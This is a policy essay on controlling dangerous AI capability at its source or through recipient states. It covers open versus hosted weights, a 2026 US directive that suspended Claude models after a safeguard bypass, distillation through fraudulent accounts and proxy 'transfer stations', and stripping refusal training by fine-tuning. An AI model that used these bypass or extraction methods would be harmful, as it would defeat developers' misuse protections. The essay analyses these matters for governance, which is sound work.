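# Governing AI at its source or through the states that receive it

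## How AI capability reaches a state, and where it can be governed

Advanced AI models come mainly from companies in the United States and China, and the specialised chips behind them come from a small number of suppliers. Most other governments that use such models got them, or the means to make them, from abroad. The uses range from routine administration to cyberattacks and weapons research. A government worried about the dangerous uses can apply *source controls* (rules on developers, the publication of models and chip exports) in the *supplier states*. It can also deal directly with the *recipient states* through agreements, conditions, assistance or pressure. How much risk source controls remove depends on how the capability reaches a state and whether anyone can still stop its use after it arrives.

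### Weights, training and inference

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. The model learns these during training and uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. *Training* is the computation that sets the weights. For the best models, it requires clusters that may hold hundreds of thousands of leading chips, according to Toner in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. *Inference* is running the finished model, and a single copy needs far fewer chips. *Fine-tuning* is a short extra round of training that changes how an existing model behaves, at a small fraction of the original cost. A state that obtains finished weights therefore skips the most expensive step.

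A *hosted* model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it over the internet. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, most developers withhold the training data and code. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but the weights are enough for them to repurpose it.

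Two easily confused measures of risk recur in this debate. *Marginal risk*, as defined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is the extent to which a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Residual risk* is what remains after safeguards are applied; for recipient states, it is the risk that source controls leave in place. A release can pose little marginal risk while residual risk stays high. If a Chinese laboratory has already published a model that helps with hacking, an equally capable American model adds little risk, but the hacking problem is as large as before. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that successive releases can together substantially increase total risk even when each one looks acceptable alone.

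### Four routes

The simplest way for a government to use a foreign model is to rent it. Its officials or contractors send requests to a hosted model and receive answers. The developer can vet customers, watch for misuse and disable accounts, and the developer's own government can order it to cut people off. These blocks keep working because the model never leaves the developer's servers. OpenAI told NTIA, the US agency that published *Geopolitical Considerations*, that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked groups using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models in cyber operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company.

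Blocking a hosted model can cut off more people than the order targets. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order did take effect, whereas no government could make such an order effective against a published model. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Training a model takes longer than a day, so GLM-5.2 was already on its way, and the timing is weak evidence for the claim by the law and security site Lawfare that the release was the market's response. The timing also does not show whether GLM-5.2 could do what the withdrawn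 models did.

Timing matters most when AI capability reaches a state through downloaded weights. Before publication, the developer can withhold the weights, and a government with the legal power can forbid their release. Afterwards, nobody can recall them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way. The model has over 3 million downloads a month from the model repository Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped distributing the file, it would be harder to find, but existing copies would still run and their holders could still share them.

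Safeguards do not reliably stay with a released model either. Developers of hosted models use filters to catch dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can run the model without them. Developers also train models to refuse, but Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo this, and that an attacker can use the model itself to write them. One competent team can then publish the altered model for people who lack the skill to do this themselves. Corrections from the developer reach only those who choose to install them. Legal terms have not reliably prevented misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited. The developer sees none of this because the model runs on the user's own machines. Companies that favour openness accept that release means losing control.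 Z.ai co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues, which states that a published model cannot be closed again, and NVIDIA's letter praising open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that released weights are beyond their developer's control.

Even after download, the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This eases concern about lone criminals but does little to ease concern about governments. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models, among them GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, are Chinese. Beijing is therefore the government best placed to block their publication, which is awkward for Washington.

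A state can also buy or rent chips, either to train its own model or to run one it has downloaded. Chip companies and their governments can refuse the sale. After delivery they have much less control, because the chip will run whatever its owner loads onto it and the supplier can only withhold future sales. Rented chips stay in someone else's data centre, where the operator can end the contract, but the customer keeps any weights it has already trained and copied out. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but observes that laboratories such as DeepSeek have adapted with more efficient methods.

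The last route is to take the capability without the developer's consent. A state can steal the weights of a closed model, and the main barrier is the developer's security. Closed-model companies spend heavily on this, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024). Like a published copy, a stolen one cannot be recalled, though fewer people have it at first. *Distillation* is a less direct method, in which the copier puts many questions to a hosted model and trains another model on the answers. The developer can close the accounts it catches but cannot recover the answers already collected, which leaves only punishment. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes how some US officials in 2026 suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation.

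Governments mix these routes. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* summarises an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and the developers of 40 of those disclose how they built them: 17 from scratch, 19 on top of an existing open-weight model, and 4 both ways. That means 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on weights that somebody else published. Closing one route may push a state to another, so the effect of closing it depends on how good the substitute is.

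### Allies, non-aligned states and adversaries

Allies and partners of the United States mostly use hosted American models and American-designed chips, so US controls easily affect them, often unintentionally. The June directive made no exception for friendly countries. These countries tend to worry about dependence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* considers Chinese open models as a way for Europe to reduce its dependence, and concludes that adopting them uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. Engagement has the strongest basis with allies and partners, because both sides have something to trade and reasons to keep trading. They are also the recipients least likely to misuse AI against the supplier.

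Non-aligned states can get AI models from both the United States and China. Two days after the June directive, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. If Washington withholds a hosted model from such a country, Chinese weights are still available. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop, reports that these governments chiefly want assured access and protection against a foreign "kill switch". Cyberattacks and engineered pathogens have so far had little place in their debates about AI. The memo raises the possibility of trading frontier access for safety and security commitments, but it also identifies obstacles. Many governments do not trust American assurances, some have nothing Washington wants in exchange, and finance ministries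 worried about informal jobs put less value on a promise to guard against catastrophe.

Sanctioned adversaries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea have little lawful access to lose. Refusing them chips and hosted accounts can still raise their costs, but they can download published weights like anyone else. NTIA warned that countries of concern could build open models into military and intelligence work on their own machines, where American developers could not see it. It also said that nobody knew how much these models would add to what such countries could already do. Engagement is also weakest with these states, because a supplier that has already cut off trade has few inducements left to offer, and compliance with an agreement about software on a military server would be hard to verify. China fits none of these groups because it supplies models to the rest of the world while American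 chip controls treat it as an adversary.

### Control the supply, or deal with what has spread

One view holds that few suppliers make everything that matters, so controls on them cover most of the risk. Toner, who disagrees, names Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as its clearest exponents. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that could be catastrophically misused, and building in safeguards against helping attackers. They are mainly concerned with terrorists and other malicious actors, but the reasoning extends to most states. Schiffer (2026) criticises this strategy in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* but accepts its main premise, that most governments will never have the resources to build a frontier model from scratch. If so, any frontier AI such a government has came from a supplier that sold it, published it or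 lost it. The US and Chinese governments could together decide a great deal. They may have reason to do so, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest.

The opposing view is that suppliers can't control capability once it has spread, so people have to deal with it where it is used. Toner argues that training the best model of the day costs more every year, while matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls on the most advanced models can therefore remain effective, but controls on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, have to become more invasive each year while achieving less. Enriched uranium, the target of nuclear controls, was easier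 to control. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting what people build and how it spreads becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and obstructs good uses along with bad ones.

Toner still favors delaying the spread of dangerous abilities. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon have and can prepare by repairing infrastructure software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Potential victims can do this without the recipient government's agreement, so the case for adaptation does not by itself justify engaging with that government. Someone could accept everything Toner says about cost curves and still think that talking to Tehran about its downloaded models is a waste of time.

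How much a supplier can achieve by withholding its best AI from a state depends largely on which of Toner's two targets the danger resembles. A military that wants better AI than its rivals is chasing the frontier, so keeping it a generation behind does some good. A security service that wants to break into badly defended hospitals needs only a model that is good enough for the task, and it may be able to download one for free next year.

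The length of the delay does not settle the dispute. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it in July 2026 at four to seven months for cyber skills. One side sees that as time gained, while the other sees it as the time left before other controls are needed. Evidence of what happens when a government is refused a model would be more useful. The case for supply control is stronger if that government goes without, or settles for something clearly worse for the purpose. It is also stronger if the worst incidents involve hosted models. NTIA observed that the state-linked groups OpenAI caught were using closed models, which suggests that adversaries may continue to do so even when open ones are available. If Beijing withheld its strongest weights, source control would reach further than Washington could extend it alone.

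Evidence for the opposing view would include cases in which states did serious damage with models they had downloaded months earlier, or replaced a withheld model within weeks with little loss. Such cases still wouldn't prove that engagement works. Evidence for that would be a government changing how it used a model already on its own servers because of another government's offer or threat.

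## Controls on US developers and the weights they publish

American developers have the most control over the models they host, because every request from a foreign user goes to a server the developer runs. In October 2026, OpenAI described in detail how it had used this control to ban two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one apparently run from Russia and the other from Iran, that were planting political stories in foreign media.

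### How a provider finds and bans state-linked users

The first barrier is OpenAI's block on access from Russia. The Russian operators evaded it with VPNs, which relay a connection through another country so that it seems to start there. The Iranian group also used VPNs, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A regional block therefore stops casual users, but investigators have to find determined users by other signs.

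One such sign is the language of the prompts, which was mostly Russian for the Russian operators and mostly Persian for the Iranians. This is weak evidence on its own, since many emigrants also write in those languages. What users ask for is stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the operators told ChatGPT to write comments in English and hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian, an instruction that OpenAI could see but readers of the comments could not.

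Investigators then match what an account produced with what has appeared in public. The earlier case began with AI-generated posts that OpenAI found on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The posts led OpenAI to the website of the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. In the October case, OpenAI connected the Iranian accounts to seven invented journalists and almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets.

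Working out who is in charge is harder, but in this case the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports. These discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions at the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from them that the group probably controlled the center rather than working for it. The center's local staff apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. If the operators had used a downloaded model, the reports would have stayed on their own computers.

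The last step is to close the accounts and publish the findings. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI attributed neither campaign to a government agency. The Russian operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence network, far more than about any other Russian organisation. The Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial contractor. Calling these users "state-linked" is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI did not establish which officials, if any, gave the orders.

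These were also the most successful influence campaigns that OpenAI had reported. It rated the Russian one 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale; few earlier cases had scored above 2. One fake recording, in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off La Paz, drew an official denial. The Iranian articles that OpenAI identified date from July 2025 to October 2026, so that operation ran for over a year before the ban, though it may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

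The bans took away less than those ratings suggest. OpenAI observed that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier. The Social Research Center's staff had written much of its material themselves. The operators kept their staff and their contacts among editors after losing their accounts, and exposure may have hurt them more than the loss of a writing tool. That tool is also easy to replace, since a free downloaded model would probably do for drafting pitches and social media comments. OpenAI had already noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each provider may see only part of an operation.

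### Proxies, distillation and theft

Copying a model by distillation takes far more accounts than an influence operation, which needs only a few. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A simple cap on usage would therefore miss much of the traffic unless it also shut out ordinary customers.

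In September, three US security agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three laboratories already accused. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says all six companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

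The agencies describe a supply chain built to survive bans. The companies send some requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out information about the user, and others through a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get around regional blocks. Teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers in case the provider has started to tamper with them.

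China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the charge, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The technique is common, and the American agencies accept that it has legitimate uses, but their complaint is about restricted access and false accounts. They also claim that distillation forms the core of these companies' development strategy, which the published figures can't support. Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that its figures do not show how much the practice matters across China's AI sector. Counting exchanges measures the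 scale of an attempt to copy Claude, but not how much worse the resulting model would have been without Claude's answers.

Anthropic tightened its defences against copying in October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a function called "preserved thinking", which limits users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. Software that uses a hosted model often resends the whole conversation with each request, so someone trying to copy the model can rewrite that history to extract its reasoning, which is valuable training material. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. These measures make each useful answer more expensive to collect.

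Distillation matters to other recipient states because several of the accused companies publish their weights. Anthropic can refuse an Iranian agency an account, but if a Chinese laboratory distils Claude and publishes the resulting model, the agency can download it and get some of Claude's ability. Refusing the account still denies the agency the original model, which is usually better.

Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without an account. The September advisory concerns models' answers rather than stolen files, but people outside an approved group have obtained weights before. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy on the message board 4chan. This was a leak rather than espionage, but Meta still could not cut off access to the copy by closing accounts.

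### The June 2026 directive

Bans remove individual users. In June 2026, the US government instead tried to cut off every foreigner at once.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos, which has fewer, went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards by prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

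The two sides disagree about how serious this was, and Rozenshtein gives both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

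Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, not what a more determined attacker might have got from the same bypass. But if the result is right, the reported bypass added almost no risk, because a foreign attacker could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The licence requirement took effect at once and applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours but kept its other models available.

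Lawyers call this instrument an "is informed" letter. It lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company privately, without the usual public rulemaking, that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never this broadly. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

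Commerce reversed the order in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. Anthropic then restored that model to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1.

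In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also offered the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, quick notice of significant bypasses and computing power for joint research. The order's lasting results were therefore a stricter filter and closer supervision of one American company. Both may reduce foreign misuse, but neither required shutting out customers in Canada and Japan for 18 days.

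Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* concedes that the shutdown may have gained some time, but argues that similar abilities were already available elsewhere. It cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview did so in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is more capable, and the test did not include Mythos 5. The results still suggest that blocking one company's model left attackers with a close American competitor, GPT-5.5, which was under no such order.

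### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

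It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the bypass. Outputs might count too, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. A reply containing working attack code could meet that definition. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not any type of output, and did not identify the controlled items that the outputs would help someone make.

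The government's case looks weakest on access. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users see its answers but not its weights or source code. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The need for such a bill suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

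Commerce's best reply is distillation. If a user can copy a model by asking it enough questions, then access gradually transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The possibility of extraction alone has therefore not been enough to trigger the rule in the past.

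The September advisory describes extraction as an organised business, which gives Commerce better evidence than it had in June. That evidence would support restrictions on accounts whose behaviour suggests extraction. It does much less to justify cutting off Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada. Legion sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, and Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later, but that did not settle whether it could impose another.

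Other laws might give the US government a stronger legal basis for acting against particular adversaries. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them protects "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech argues that Fable qualifies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance which abilities worry the government.

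The legal uncertainty has a limited practical effect on sanctioned states, because OpenAI already refuses users in Russia without any such order. It matters more for countries where American developers want to do business. A government that lacks the power to control access there has to ask developers for restraint, as it did with GPT-5.6.

### Control number 4E091 and the exclusion for published weights

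The US government wrote a rule for weights before it tried to control access. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its limits on chip exports. The rule also added control number 4E091 to the list of items that may need an export licence. According to the Japanese company Timewell, this entry covered the weights of advanced closed models trained with more than about 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

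Under 4E091, a company could need a licence to copy its closed weights to a data centre abroad, but it needed none to publish the same weights for anyone to download. This follows an older principle that US export regulations generally exclude published information and software, partly to protect free access to information.

In the rule, Commerce justified the exclusion by judging that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. It also noted that the best open-weight models were less advanced than the best closed ones. Tech Policy Press gives a more practical explanation, that nobody can contain a model's worldwide distribution after publication. These reasons lead to different policies. Commerce's judgment could change if open-weight models became dangerous enough. The practical explanation only rules out controls after publication, so a government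 could accept it and still require a licence before publication.

The threshold has its own weakness because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less training. A distilled model could therefore stay below 10^26 operations and still do much of what the original, which exceeds the threshold, can do.

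4E091 has had little practical effect. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown says the administration has chosen not to enforce it. The difference hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because the rule would not have stopped publication even if Commerce had enforced it.

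### What American companies publish

Meta's choices show how much depends on company policy. After the first Llama leaked, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download, including most businesses. A year later it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the policy in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because adversaries are good at espionage and a model's weights can fit on a thumb drive. He thought closure would mostly disadvantage the United States and its allies.

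Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, but that July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, which runs only on the company's own servers. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. No export rule forced the change, but it meant foreign governments could no longer count on downloading Meta's newest model, although the Llama files they already had kept working.

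Other American companies have moved toward publishing weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger version for biological and cyber misuse to see what an attacker could do with it. Even then it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" risk level. The test was a voluntary form of control at the source, and OpenAI set the passing standard itself. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI.

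### The argument over restricting American releases

By July 2026, Washington was considering limits on open-weight models, and Beijing was reportedly considering export limits. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought it nearly certain that Washington would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". According to Zhou, by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

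Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, Lawfare reported. Their position is partly commercial. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Meta signed even though it had kept the weights of Muse Spark to itself. Their commercial interest doesn't make the warning wrong, because a broad rule would also burden the universities, small companies and security researchers who rely on published weights and can't afford to train their own models.

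In a policy essay in June, days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have the power to block or deter the deployment of a frontier model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Amodei has a commercial stake, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and free weights compete with it. Still, the proposal fits open-weight models particularly well, because an assessment is only useful if it comes before publication.

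Tech Policy Press similarly argues that safety reviews mean little unless the government can ban the models that fail them, including open-weight ones. It considers the objection that a ban is unenforceable, illustrating it with the reporter Tony Peng's remark that published weights spread worldwide within minutes. This objection is strong against banning a model that is already public, but much weaker against a rule that stops an American company from publishing one, because American courts can reach the company's offices, bank accounts and executives.

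Export controls would be a clumsy way to impose such a rule. Just Security points out that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. Just Security recommends judging each model separately, which could spare weaker models while letting the government stop the rare release that gives attackers substantial new help.

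The First Amendment also limits these controls. Unlike a licence to ship a chip, which regulates trade in a physical object, a licence to post weights on a public website regulates publication, and American courts are hostile to requiring government permission to publish. In the 1990s, federal courts began to treat source code as protected speech. It is less clear that weights qualify, because no person writes them or can read them as an argument, and they work more like a machine than a text. The government could probably defend a narrow rule based on measured dangers more easily than a general ban on publishing large models.

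Opponents of restriction also warn that it would drive foreign governments to Chinese suppliers. After the June directive, Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they would not depend on others. Lawfare treats such reactions as evidence of lost trust, but they are mostly sales pitches. They show that suppliers expected customers to worry about another order even after Washington had reversed the June directive, but not that any government switched suppliers.

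If a foreign government switches to an equally capable Chinese model it can download, the American restriction has not reduced what that government can do, and Washington has lost whatever influence it had through the American developer's choices about training and testing. Restricting American weights would make a real difference only if the withheld model were clearly better at some dangerous task than anything a foreign government could already download. American companies publish few such models because they usually keep their strongest ones closed.

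## Chinese open weights and Beijing's power over them

A foreign government that can't get an American model can usually download a Chinese one. Four companies make the best-known Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group that makes Qwen; Zhipu, which makes GLM and calls itself Z.ai abroad; and Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes Kimi. None of them needs Washington's permission to publish model weights. Beijing could stop them, and in October 2026 it proposed an export licensing system that would cover their strongest models.

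### Why the companies give their models away

Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the companies have good commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. A start-up that releases a strong model attracts investors and recruits. Chinese developers also don't have enough chips to serve every user of a popular model while training their next one, and if the weights are public, users supply their own hardware. Alibaba can hope that people who build on Qwen will rent its cloud servers.

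The Chinese government benefits too. DeepSeek's January 2025 release showed that China was closer to the American frontier than most people had thought, probably including many Chinese officials. Cheap Chinese models also undercut American companies' prices while Washington restricts China's chip supply.

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, that open weights are a state strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with an ecosystem that users find hard to leave. State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers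 bear heavy losses.

This is decent evidence that Beijing encourages and pays for open release, but weaker evidence that Beijing planned it, since the companies had their own reasons and an academic paper is not a government programme. The committees compare Chinese models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. But a telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, whereas a downloaded model would keep working if Moonshot went bankrupt, and its users depend on the developer mainly for the next version.

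The committees have a stronger point about that next version. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a company that built its products around a free model may have to pay for the successor or keep the old one. The developers' investors will also want a return. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Meta stopped publishing its newest model even though no export rule required it to, and a Chinese company could do the same for similar reasons.

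### How far the models have spread

Alibaba announced in September 2025 that users had downloaded Qwen models more than 600 million times and had built over 170,000 other models from them. Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of Hugging Face downloads over the preceding year, slightly more than models from American developers. These figures are over a year old and predate Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the current Qwen models.

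Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Automated systems inflate the total by fetching the same file repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. The House committees add that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They requested documents from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and concluded that American companies already use Chinese models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said publicly in October 2025 that its customer service software relied heavily on Qwen.

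Outside the United States, some governments announce which models they build on, as Rio de Janeiro did with its Qwen-based model. A foreign intelligence service has no reason to announce this, and its download looks like anyone else's, so nobody can tell from public statistics how many hostile agencies use Chinese open-weight models.

### What Washington can do about Chinese releases

Zhipu's record shows that American pressure has had little effect on publication. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company still published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in September. According to the House committees, an American developer found GLM-5.3 about as good at building complete cyber exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

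The Entity List restricts what Zhipu can buy, but not what it can give away or who can download it. Losing American suppliers may have made GLM-5.3 slower or more expensive to train, but a foreign government that wants the finished model doesn't bear those added training costs.

Washington has harsher options. The Treasury could forbid Americans from all dealings with Zhipu, or the government could try to make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the weights. But an agency in Tehran could still download the same file from China through ModelScope, Alibaba's own repository, so these measures would mainly reduce American use. The House committees recommend more modest steps: building an American alternative, finding out which models American organisations are running, sharing threat information, punishing illicit distillation and working with allies.

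The Chinese government is in a much better position to stop a release. Webster has no doubt that it could do so by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials may not have looked closely at each one, but it is hard to believe that they overlooked the country's most famous models.

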